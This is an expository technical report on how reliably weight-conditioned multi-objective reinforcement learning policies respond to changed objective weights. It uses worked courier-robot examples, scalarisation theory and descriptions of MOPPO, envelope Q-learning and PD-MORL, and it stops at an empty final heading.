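# How reliably multi-objective reinforcement learning policies respond when the weights on their objectives change

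## Objectives, weights and policies that take weights as input

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in some environment. It receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards, one for each objective its users care about, and how much each should count is left open. Some of these systems take a list of weights as input, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy saved. The user can change the weights later without retraining the agent, but its behaviour may not change in the way the user asked for.

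Many problems have several objectives. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a hydroelectric reservoir whose operators want power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but cannot get the best result on all three at once. Engineers usually combine such objectives into one number, with a large penalty for a flood and a bonus for each unit of power. They then train a policy, look at the result, and adjust the penalties until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves an engineer guessing at a trade-off that somebody else, such as a government, should decide. People also change their minds about the trade-off, and the engineer then has to repeat the process.

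### From one reward to several

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it fixes the probability of each action. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average over many runs of

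r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to 10.

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward, which at each step is a vector with one number per objective. The return of a policy is therefore a vector too. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) stress in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that vectors, unlike single numbers, often cannot be ranked against each other.

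In an invented example, a courier robot has two objectives, speed and saving battery, and can behave in only three ways. In behaviour A, it drives at full speed and earns 1 point for speed and 0.1 for battery at every step, which with γ = 0.9 gives a return vector of A = (10, 1). In behaviour B, it drives at a steady pace and earns 0.6 on each objective per step, so B = (6, 6). In behaviour C, it drives slowly and coasts where it can, and C = (1, 10). A is better than B on speed and worse on battery, and nothing in the process itself determines which is better overall.

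One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A courier that kept B's pace but stopped needlessly at corners might return (5, 4). B dominates it, so no user who values both speed and battery has a reason to choose it. The Pareto front is the set of attainable return vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. A, B and C are all on the front.

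### Linear weights

To choose from the front, someone has to say how much each objective matters. The most common way is a vector of weights w, with one non-negative number per objective and a total of 1. The set of all such vectors is called a simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. Because the total is fixed, raising one weight means lowering another, so the courier's user has only one number to set, ranging from "all speed" to "all battery". Many papers call the weights "the preference".

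Weights w turn a return vector v into a single number, the weighted sum w·v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, called the scalarised return. A policy is optimal for w if it has the highest w·v. The courier's scalarised returns are as follows.

| Weights (speed, battery) | A = (10, 1) | B = (6, 6) | C = (1, 10) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 9.1 | 6.0 | 1.9 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | B |
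| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 6.0 | 9.1 | C |

So weights of (0.9, 0.1) should produce the fast robot, (0.5, 0.5) the steady one, and (0.1, 0.9) the frugal one.

Roijers and colleagues describe a weight as what one unit of an objective adds to the total, so a weight of 0.9 on speed does not mean "90 per cent speed". In their example of a mine, the objectives are kilos of different minerals and the weights are the day's prices. Like a price per kilo, a weight depends on the unit. If the courier's battery savings are measured in units a tenth of the size, the three return vectors become (10, 10), (6, 60) and (1, 100). The weights (0.9, 0.1) then give totals of 10, 11.4 and 10.9, and select B instead of A, although nothing about the robot has changed. Hayes and colleagues also warn that the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear, so an engineer who wants twice the average output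 from a power plant cannot simply double the reward for output.

Linear weights also cannot select some reasonable behaviours. Suppose that B returned only (5, 5). It would still be on the Pareto front, since neither A nor C dominates it. But A and C score 5.5 each at equal weights, and at any other setting one of them scores higher still, so B never wins. In the plot of speed against battery, B lies in a dent in the front, and linear weights reach only the points on the outward-bulging edge, called the convex hull. One way around this is to toss a coin between A and C before each run, which gives an average of (5.5, 5.5). Some users would accept that, but Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably not want their medicine chosen at random. The limitation may matter less for robots. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), who present *AMOR*, a system for controlling animated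 characters and robots, describe the front in continuous robot control as typically convex.

### Three ways to serve many weights

If the weights never change, the vector of rewards is hardly a complication. Weighting and averaging can trade places,

w·E[r₀ + γr₁ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + …],

where E stands for the average over runs. An engineer can therefore multiply each reward vector by w as it arrives and train on the resulting number with any ordinary algorithm. (This works because the weighting is linear. A commuter whose employer fines every late arrival has a utility that no weighted sum of average returns can express.)

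The simplest way to handle many sets of weights is then to train a new policy for each one, which works but is slow. Alegre and colleagues train controllers that make a simulated body follow recorded human motion, using seven reward terms for properties such as joint angles, velocities and smoothness. Finding weights that produce the intended motion usually takes trial and error, and with the standard method each trial requires a full training run. Moving to a real robot requires another round of tuning, because smoothness typically needs a much higher weight on hardware than in simulation.

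Another option is to compute a set of policies beforehand and store each with its return vector v. Once the weights w are known, a program computes w·v for each stored policy and runs the one with the highest result. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that has to balance commuters' time against the cost of pollution credits, whose price changes daily. Its planners may not be able to compute a new plan every day, but they can compute a set once and choose from it each morning.

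The set of stored policies can be small. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abels, Roijers and colleagues built a test environment in which a cart digs up two ores and burns fuel. In its default form, the space of weights divides into seven regions, each with its own optimal policy, so seven stored policies would cover all possible weights. They also describe an older compromise by Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in which the agent saves its policy whenever the weights change and starts training for the new weights from whichever saved policy scores best under them. But in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan argued that the number of policies can grow a great deal with the size of the problem, which they considered the main drawback of storing a set.

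The remaining approach is to train one policy that receives the weights as an input. An ordinary policy, π(a | s), maps a state to action probabilities. A weight-conditioned policy, π(a | s, w), also called preference-conditioned, adds a weight vector to the input. In practice it is a neural network that takes the weights alongside the sensor data. The weights vary during training, often with a new random draw for each episode, so that the network learns to act under all of them.

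Abels and colleagues trained an early network of this kind on their ore cart, with the camera image and the current prices as inputs. Yang and colleagues had a similar aim, and one of their applications was a virtual assistant that has to balance success at a task against brevity. Someone asking for a weather report may welcome detail that a driver at a junction would not want.

Policies that take weights as input are attractive because they save parameters. Policies for neighbouring weights tend to have much in common, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), which classifies methods in the field, lists sharing parameters between them as a main benefit of this approach. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method gets better results than ensembles of separate policies while using up to 99 per cent fewer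 parameters. That result is self-reported and comes from benchmarks chosen for the paper, but replacing many networks with one would save parameters under almost any method.

The term "single-policy" has different meanings in different papers. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a weight-conditioned policy that covers all weights, while Yang and colleagues use it for methods that find the best policy for one given set of weights.

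A weight-conditioned policy is more economical than a stored set of policies, but its response to the weights is less certain. With a stored set, an explicit comparison of w·v decides which policy runs, so if the stored return vectors are accurate, a change of weights that ought to change the choice will change it. A weight-conditioned policy has no such comparison and takes the weights as extra inputs to a network. Only training determines whether those inputs have a large effect, a small one, or none.

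### Whether the weights work as a control

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) examine this gap in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define controllability as "the degree to which changes in preference yield the desired changes in behavior". For the courier, this concerns whether the robot saves more battery when the user moves the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

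They name two properties that a controllable policy should have. Its returns should depend on the weights in some structured way, and different weights should produce measurably different returns. These properties are not quite enough, because a courier that slowed down when its user asked for speed and sped up when its user asked for economy would have both. The word "desired" in the definition rules this out by requiring the change to go in the direction of the request. How to measure controllability depends on what one assumes about how returns should follow weights.

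Controllability and solution quality are separate properties, and a policy can have either without the other. Suppose the perverse courier just described produces exactly the vectors A, B and C, but with A and C swapped. Its three behaviours are still the best attainable, so someone who looked at the three return vectors without checking which weights produced which would find nothing wrong. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a weight-conditioned controller for a four-legged robot, likewise notes that a policy on a real machine can come close to a broad Pareto front and still be an unreliable interface if the weights map inconsistently to what the robot does.

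A badly trained courier robot might return (5, 1) when the user sets the weights to (0.9, 0.1), (3, 3) at equal weights, and (1, 5) at (0.1, 0.9). Its returns shift in the right direction each time the weights change. Yet a robot that ignored the weights and always ran behaviour B, returning (6, 6), would do better on both objectives at all three settings. A user choosing between the two should take the second robot, which is a good reason to judge policies on more than controllability.

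Taking weights as input does not guarantee that a policy will respond to them as intended. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, a study of simulated humanoid robots, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that should prioritise speed in one setting and energy in another. They warn that raising one weight may barely change the behaviour it is meant to control, or may change something else. An operator who shifts a courier robot's weights towards saving battery does so because the charge is low or the way back is long, and may have no other way to slow the robot down. Unless somebody has checked beforehand that changing the weights changes the outcome, the operator may not find out that it doesn't until the robot runs out of charge on the way back.

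## How an optimal policy responds when the weights change

Judging whether a policy responds wrongly to its weights requires knowing how a policy that is optimal at every setting of the weights would respond. Even the optimal policy's response is less orderly than a user might expect. It can stay flat over most of a weight's range and then jump, and it can deliver less of an objective whose weight has just gone up. The derivations and numerical examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is named, except that the first inequality is a standard result economists call the law of supply.

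### The direction of the response

Let v be the return vector of an optimal policy under weights w, and v′ its return vector under new weights w′. Each is the best choice under its own weights, so

w·v ≥ w·v′ and w′·v′ ≥ w′·v.

Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to one side gives

(w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0.

Multiplying each objective's change in weight by its change in return and adding up the products never gives a negative total. This holds for any environment, any set of attainable return vectors, and any way of breaking ties between equally good policies.

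When the courier's user moves the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the weights change by (−0.8, 0.8). An optimal courier switches from A = (10, 1) to C = (1, 10), a change of (−9, 9). Multiplying the two changes objective by objective and adding the results gives 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4. The perverse courier, which swaps A and C, scores −14.4, so it cannot be optimal at both settings. At each setting it earns 1.9 instead of a possible 9.1, and the two shortfalls of 7.2 add up to 14.4, the size of its negative score.

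A courier that ignores the weights scores exactly 0, which satisfies the inequality. So the inequality can be used to detect a courier that responds in the wrong direction, but not one that doesn't respond at all.

### Raising a single weight

Most users will want to know whether raising the weight on speed gets them more speed. If the other weights keep their ratios to each other, an optimal policy's speed return cannot fall, but it may stay the same.

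Suppose the weight on objective 1 rises from a to b, and the other objectives share what is left in fixed proportions, as when (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Let m be the average of the other returns in those proportions. The scalarised return is then a·v₁ + (1 − a)·m before the change and b·v₁ + (1 − b)·m after it, so the problem behaves as if it had two objectives. Write x for the change in v₁ between the old optimum and the new one, and y for the change in m. The two optimality inequalities become

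a·x + (1 − a)·y ≤ 0,

b·x + (1 − b)·y ≥ 0.

Multiplying the upper line by (1 − b) and the lower line by (1 − a), then subtracting, cancels the terms in y and leaves (b − a)·x ≥ 0. Since b is larger than a, x cannot be negative.

With two objectives, there is only one other weight, so the condition that the other weights keep the same ratios to each other always holds. An optimal courier whose only objectives are speed and battery therefore never slows down when its user raises the weight on speed.

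The guarantee covers only the objective whose weight the user raised. The other returns cannot rise on average (y ≤ 0), but an individual one can. Suppose an environment offers only the return vectors (0, 0, 4) and (2, 1, 0). An optimal policy obtains (0, 0, 4) under weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (2, 1, 0) under weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The return on the second objective therefore rises from 0 to 1 even though its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

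### When the other weights change their ratios

The courier now has three objectives (speed, battery and punctuality) and two possible behaviours. In behaviour P, it hurries to arrive on time, for a return of (1, 0, 2). In behaviour Q, it moves slowly, arrives late and saves its battery, for a return of (0, 2, 0).

| Weights (speed, battery, punctuality) | P = (1, 0, 2) | Q = (0, 2, 0) | Optimal speed return |
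|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

The optimal speed return has fallen even though the weight on speed has risen. Under the first setting, the courier was fast mainly because its user wanted punctuality, which brought speed with it. The second setting drops punctuality altogether and gives most of the weight to battery, and the extra 0.1 on speed is far too small to make up for that. Q is also optimal at weights of (0.4, 0.55, 0.05), so punctuality's weight doesn't have to be zero for this to happen. If the user had raised speed to 0.4 and kept battery and punctuality at their old ratio of 1 to 6, P would have remained optimal.

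This is consistent with the law of supply. The weights change by (0.1, 0.5, −0.6) and the returns by (−1, 2, −2). The products of these changes sum to 2.1. The inequality constrains only this sum, so any single term can be negative.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call it a natural, though often implicit, assumption under linear weights that each objective's return varies monotonically with its own weight. With three or more objectives, an optimal policy can violate this assumption, so when testing a trained policy, a rank correlation below 1 between a weight and its return does not by itself prove a fault.

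The assumption does hold on average. If a tester draws weight vectors uniformly from the simplex, the average optimal speed return never falls as the weight on speed rises, although it may fall between two particular settings. This is because the ratios among the other weights are statistically independent of the weight on speed, and for each fixed set of ratios, the optimal speed return cannot fall as that weight rises. In the example, P is optimal whenever the battery weight is at most (2 − w₁)/4, where w₁ is the weight on speed. This is true of half the settings with w₁ = 0, 61 per cent at w₁ = 0.3, 67 per cent at w₁ = 0.4, and all of them from w₁ = 2/3 upwards.

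### Steps, flat stretches and units

Monotone does not mean gradual. Back in the two-objective courier, with w₁ as the weight on speed, the three behaviours have scalarised returns of

A: 1 + 9w₁, B: 6, C: 10 − 9w₁.

C is best up to w₁ = 4/9 (about 0.444), B from there to 5/9 (about 0.556), and A above that. The optimal policy changes only at these two thresholds. If a user moves the speed weight from 0.6 to 0.95, the robot's behaviour stays the same, even though it is behaving optimally. Moving the weight from 0.44 to 0.56 takes the robot from its slowest behaviour to its fastest.

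The rate at which the courier trades speed for battery determines each switching point. Going from A to B, the courier loses 4 units of speed and gains 5 units of battery, so the trade breaks even when 4w₁ = 5(1 − w₁), or w₁ = 5/9. Going from B to C, it loses 5 units of speed and gains 4 of battery, so the trade breaks even at w₁ = 4/9. The two rates are similar, so both switches fall within the middle ninth of the range.

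The weights at which the optimal policy switches depend on the units of each objective. If an engineer records speed in units a tenth of the size, the return vectors become (100, 1), (60, 6) and (10, 10), and the switches move to 2/27 (about 0.074) and 1/9 (about 0.111). The robot now runs at full speed over the top 89 per cent of the range. In general, multiplying the first objective's rewards by k moves a switch from w₁ to w₁/(w₁ + k(1 − w₁)). Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate even at a small weight. Rescaling changes the range of weights that leads to each behaviour, but not which behaviours are on the Pareto front or their order along it.

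An engineer can undo the distortion by dividing each objective by its range, but this does not space the policy switches evenly across the weights. In the original courier example, speed and battery both run from 1 to 10, yet the optimal policy is still one extreme or the other over 89 per cent of the weight range.

Real environments usually allow far more than three behaviours, so the steps may be much finer. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, Li and colleagues show that neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to policies that choose a different action in only one state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for long-run average costs and apply it to a sensor that must limit its transmissions to save energy. Each corner of that sensor's front is a threshold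 policy, under which the sensor transmits only once some quantity has passed a set level. As saving energy becomes more important, an optimal sensor would move its threshold one step at a time. But changing the action in a single state can greatly affect the returns if the agent visits that state often.

The steps disappear when the front curves smoothly. If the attainable returns filled a quarter circle of radius 10, for example, the optimal speed return would be 10w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²), which changes whenever w₁ does. So whether a plateau is a defect depends on the front. De las Heras Molins and colleagues saw some of their trained agents' returns level off past a certain weight, but we can't tell from the plateau alone whether the policy or the environment caused it.

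### Dents in the front and randomised policies

Linear weights miss the steady courier that returned only (5, 5) because that point lies in a dent in the boundary of the attainable set. Choosing the best w·v amounts to sliding a straight line, at an angle fixed by w, in from outside the set until it touches a point, and the line touches one side of the dent before it can reach a point inside. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, list this as the main defect of linear weights.

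Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this worry is largely misplaced in reinforcement learning. They prove that the set of attainable return vectors is convex, meaning it has no dents, when policies may choose actions at random. Their result covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. It contradicts the belief, which they say had been held for more than a decade, that such sets have irregular shapes.

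One way to see why, which Lu and colleagues mention as an alternative proof and Luo and Pappas work out for average costs, is to describe a policy by what it spends its time on. For each pair of a state and an action, write down how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Each return is then a sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. The frequencies themselves only have to satisfy linear conditions: none is negative, and the flow into each state balances the flow out. A blend of two valid lists of frequencies is therefore valid too, and its returns are the same blend of the two return vectors. To carry it out, the agent chooses each action in proportion to the blended frequency. (Blending the action probabilities directly is different. Lu and colleagues show that for two policies that differ in one state this does lead to a point on the straight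 line between their returns, but an even blend need not land halfway.)

A small environment from Lu and colleagues shows both the dent in the deterministic policies' Pareto front and how it can be removed. The environment has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, and either action leaves the agent equally likely to stay or switch states. The two actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in state 0, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in state 1. Each of the four deterministic policies therefore has one vector of returns from state 0.

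| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Return vector | Range of w₁ in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | 0 to 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | 1/2 to 1 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | none |

No other deterministic policy dominates the one that returns (10, 2.5), yet no linear weights select it, so it lies in a concave part of the deterministic Pareto front. Suppose instead that an agent always takes the (10, 1) action in state 1 and takes the (5, 1) action in state 0 with probability 7/12. It returns (10, 4.5), which is equal on the first objective and better on the second. Once random choice is allowed, the policy that returns (10, 2.5) is therefore no longer on the Pareto front, and there is no reason to prefer it.

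Both positions can therefore hold, depending on which policies are allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that, for tasks of fixed length, strictly positive linear weights find exactly the Pareto-optimal policies when randomised policies are allowed, but can miss some when only deterministic ones are. Non-convex parts of the Pareto front therefore still matter where users object to decisions being made at random, or where a system runs its policy deterministically. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 19 resource-allocation problems in the style of a city-management game, deliberately includes non-convex fronts and evaluates every policy without randomness.

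Allowing randomised policies fills the dents in the front, but the optimal policy still jumps at the same weights. The attainable set now has flat faces, its corners are deterministic policies, and for almost all weights the optimum is a corner. In the table above, the blend (10, 4.5) is optimal only at exactly w₁ = 1/2, where it ties with every other point between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), so an algorithm may return any of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that such policies cannot be reached numerically, because the slightest error in the weights leads to a corner. In theory, linear weights can find nearly all of the front, but in practice they give a user access only to its corners.

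Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent receives α times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. This bends the flat faces outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that each weight vector then has exactly one optimal return vector, which moves continuously as the weights change. However, the agent no longer optimises exactly what its user asked for. A small α stays close to the original problem, but the optimal returns still change sharply over some ranges of weights. A larger α smooths these changes but reduces performance.

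### Tchebycheff scalarisation

An older alternative replaces the weighted sum. Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best attainable return on each objective taken alone. (Its usual definition adds a tiny constant to each entry, which the examples below leave out.) The policy should then minimise its worst weighted shortfall from that point,

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ).

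The courier's ideal point is (10, 10). Behaviour A falls short of it by (0, 9), B by (4, 4) and C by (9, 0). At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 4.5 for A, 2 for B and 4.5 for C, so B is the best choice. It remains so for speed weights between 4/13 (0.31) and 9/13 (0.69), a much wider range than under linear weights. If B returned only (5, 5) and no mixing were possible, it would still be best between 0.36 and 0.64. This criterion can select solutions in dents because, by a theorem that Lin and colleagues cite from earlier work, every Pareto-optimal solution minimises it for some choice of weights.

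With only three behaviours, the response still comes in steps, as it would under any rule. The difference from linear weights is larger when the courier may also mix behaviours. The optimum then generally balances the weighted shortfalls, w₁(z₁ − v₁) = w₂(z₂ − v₂), so it slides along the flat faces of the front instead of jumping between corners. Qiu and colleagues prefer the method because Tchebycheff weights can pick out each point on a face, whereas linear weights leave the whole face tied at a single setting.

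This table gives the courier's expected speed return under three rules. In the middle column, the courier chooses A, B or C at random at the start of a run, with probabilities that maximise its expected scalarised return plus the entropy of the choice (α = 1). Each behaviour's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its scalarised return.

| Weight on speed | Linear | Linear with entropy bonus | Tchebycheff with mixing |
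|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

The right response depends on what the user means by the weights, even though the Tchebycheff column looks most like the output of a working control knob. If the weights are prices, as in a mine that sells its ores, the linear column is correct by definition. At (0.9, 0.1) the Tchebycheff courier returns about (9.1, 2.1), which is worth 8.4 at those prices, when a total of 9.1 was available. If the weights instead represent how much it matters to come close to the ideal on each objective, the linear courier's response is wrong. A tester has to know which rule a policy was trained on before judging its response.

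Changing the rule does not remove the other surprises. Multiplying the speed returns by 10 moves the three-behaviour courier's upper switch from 0.69 to 0.18. The assumption that each return follows its own weight also still fails for P and Q, whose ideal point is (1, 2, 2). At weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the worst weighted shortfall is 0.2 for P and 1.2 for Q, so P is optimal. At (0.4, 0.6, 0), it is 1.2 for P and 0.4 for Q, so Q is optimal. The speed return again drops from 1 to 0 as its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

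The method also has a drawback. Because only the largest weighted shortfall counts, it can accept a solution even when another is better on one objective and no worse on the others. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two of the options are worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). If the second weight is small enough, the tiny constant in the first objective's shortfall sets the maximum for both, so the two options score the same. This cannot happen when the optimum is unique.

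Training is also harder. An engineer can no longer simply weight each reward as it arrives, because the maximum of several long-run returns does not split into a sum over steps. Luo and Pappas note that non-linear rules in general break the Bellman equation, on which most standard methods rely. That equation expresses the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The maximum also has kinks where the worst objective changes, and the gradient is undefined at those points. Lin and colleagues show gradient-based training oscillating around such a kink. For well-behaved (convex) problems, they report that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, compared with 1/ε for a smooth function.

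Their solution is to round off the kinks by minimising

μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ)/μ),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most μ times the logarithm of the number of objectives. With two objectives and μ = 0.1, that is less than 0.07. Qiu and colleagues take another route and turn the problem into a game. One player shifts a second set of weights towards whichever objective has the worst weighted shortfall, and the policy responds to the weighted sum that results. They prove that this works efficiently for randomised policies but leave the deterministic case open.

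Both versions have been used in reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues use the smooth one for the non-convex fronts in their benchmark, and Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) base a training algorithm on the weighted Tchebycheff criterion in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Linear weights are still the usual choice, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues attribute this to how simple they are to implement and how easy they are to interpret.

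## How one policy is trained for all weights, and how it can come to ignore them

A weight-conditioned policy has to learn to respond to its weights. Most training methods reward a high scalarised return averaged over many weight vectors, not the response itself, and in some environments a policy that ignores the weights gets almost the maximum return.

### Multi-objective PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning. It trains two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return the actor will earn from the current state. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more likely. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended PPO to several objectives and called the result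 MOPPO. One round of training works like this:

1. The program draws a weight vector w at random, with every point of the simplex equally likely, and keeps it for a whole run. Terekhov and Gulcehre collect eight runs at a time, each with its own weights.
2. The actor receives the state and w and acts, while the program records the reward vectors.
3. The critic also receives the state and w, and predicts one return per objective.
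4. For each step, the program adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts the critic's prediction. The result is the advantage vector, with one number per objective.
5. The program takes the weighted sum of the advantage vector, using the same w.
6. If the sum is positive, the update makes the action more likely in that state under those weights, and if it is negative, less likely. PPO stops pushing in that direction once the action's probability has moved by more than 20 per cent. The critic's parameters change to reduce its squared prediction error.

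Suppose the courier's critic predicts (6, 6), the return of the steady pace. The robot drives at full speed for one step and then goes back to its steady pace. It earns (1, 0.1) now and 0.9 × (6, 6) afterwards, for a total of (6.4, 5.5). Subtracting the critic's prediction gives an advantage vector of (0.4, −0.5). Under weights of (0.9, 0.1), the weighted sum is 0.31, so the update makes driving fast more likely. Under (0.1, 0.9), it is −0.41, so the update makes driving fast less likely.

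The same experience therefore pushes the actor in opposite directions, and w is the only input that differs between the two cases. The actor can follow both pushes if it uses w, but otherwise it can only follow their average, which is −0.05, and it stays at the steady pace. This difference between the pushes is the only thing in MOPPO that trains the actor to respond to the weights.

The weights can enter the networks in several ways. De las Heras Molins and colleagues, who use MOPPO to study controllability, append them to the observation. Terekhov and Gulcehre compare three other designs. The first has a separate first layer for each objective and blends the layers' outputs in proportion to the weights. The second turns the state and the weights into two lists of features and multiplies the lists together. The third uses the weights to generate the parameters of the networks' last layers.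 In preliminary tests, they also gave each objective its own output and blended only those outputs, but found this too inflexible.

None of these designs forces the policy to respond to the weights. For example, if the separate first layers all learn the same thing, blending them in any proportion gives the same result.

### Envelope Q-learning

Envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a single network that receives the state s and the weights w and outputs a vector Q(s, a, w) for each action a. This vector predicts the return on each objective if the agent takes that action now and then acts well for w. The agent takes the action with the highest w·Q(s, a, w) rather than using an actor.

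The weights are thus used twice, once as an input to the network and once in the weighted sum used to pick the action. The second use gives some protection if the network ignores its weight input. Suppose the courier's network does this and always predicts that the robot will return to the steady pace after the next step. Its predictions are (6.4, 5.5) for a fast step, (6, 6) for a steady one and (5.5, 6.4) for a slow one. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), the weighted sums are 6.31, 6.0 and 5.59, so the robot takes a fast step. It makes the same choice at every later step, which produces behaviour A. This works because the courier's actions are rewarded immediately. If the battery savings came only after a long detour, predictions that assume the wrong later behaviour could lead the robot to choose the wrong action.

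Training adds a second push. Q-learning adjusts each prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. In the envelope version, the target is

r + γQ(s′, a′, w′),

where s′ is the next state, and a′ and w′ are the action and the weight vector that make w·Q(s′, a′, w′) as large as possible. The search covers all actions and a random sample of other weight vectors. Suppose the network has the courier's behaviours the wrong way round, predicting about (1, 10) for weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (10, 1) for (0.1, 0.9). An ordinary update for (0.9, 0.1) would look only at predictions made for those weights. The envelope update also looks at those made for (0.1, 0.9), finds one worth 9.1 instead of 1.9, and uses it in the target.

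Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to predictions that are optimal for every weight vector. In practice, the agent uses a finite network and learns from samples of past experience and weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will respond correctly when the weights change.

### PD-MORL and its directional term

Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, keep the same network layout but change how the target chooses the next action. Instead of the highest w·Q, they look for the highest

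cos(w, Q) × w·Q,

where cos(w, Q) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the predicted return vector. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

They justify this with an example in which the objectives have different scales. An agent balances energy efficiency, scored from 0 to 1, against latency, scored from 1 to 10. The weights are (0.9, 0.1), and two actions have predicted returns of (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the agent chooses the action that favours latency, although 90 per cent of the weight is on efficiency. Multiplying each sum by the cosine term changes the scores to 0.68 and 0.13, so the agent chooses the action that favours efficiency.

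Basaklar and colleagues say that the plain weighted sum pulls training "in the wrong direction" here. If the weights state how much a unit of each objective is worth, however, the latency action is correct, because its weighted sum is 1.09 and the alternative's is 0.91. The cosine can change which behaviour counts as best. For the courier whose speed returns are ten times larger, applying this rule to the complete return vectors would make the slow behaviour best up to a speed weight of 0.26, rather than 0.07. A user who wants to save energy may welcome that, but at a speed weight of 0.25 the slow behaviour's scalarised return is 10, compared with 25.75 for the fast one.

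The rule as written also assumes positive returns. When w·Q is negative, the cosine is also negative and their product is positive, so a large loss can score higher than a small one.

Basaklar and colleagues recognise that the returns of a good solution need not point in the same direction as its weights. Before the main training, they therefore train agents at a few fixed settings, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and record the directions of their return vectors. They then replace w in the cosine with a direction interpolated between these. The method depends on these first agents being well trained. On a simulated hopping robot, the agent trained at (1, 0) returned (1778, 4971) and the one trained at (0, 1) returned (3533, 3165). As listed, the agent trained only on the first objective earned about half as much of it as the agent trained only on the second, which violates the law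 of supply and so cannot happen with optimal policies. Basaklar and colleagues call these solutions unrepresentative and expect better tuning to solve the problem. Training can therefore get the direction wrong even when each agent learns for only one setting of the weights.

PD-MORL chooses continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's motors, with an actor rather than an explicit weighted sum. Basaklar and colleagues add the angle between the weights and the predicted returns to the quantities that the actor and critic are trained to minimise. Unlike MOPPO's training, this directly favours returns that match the weights, even where a better match would hardly change the scalarised return.

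### Pareto set learning

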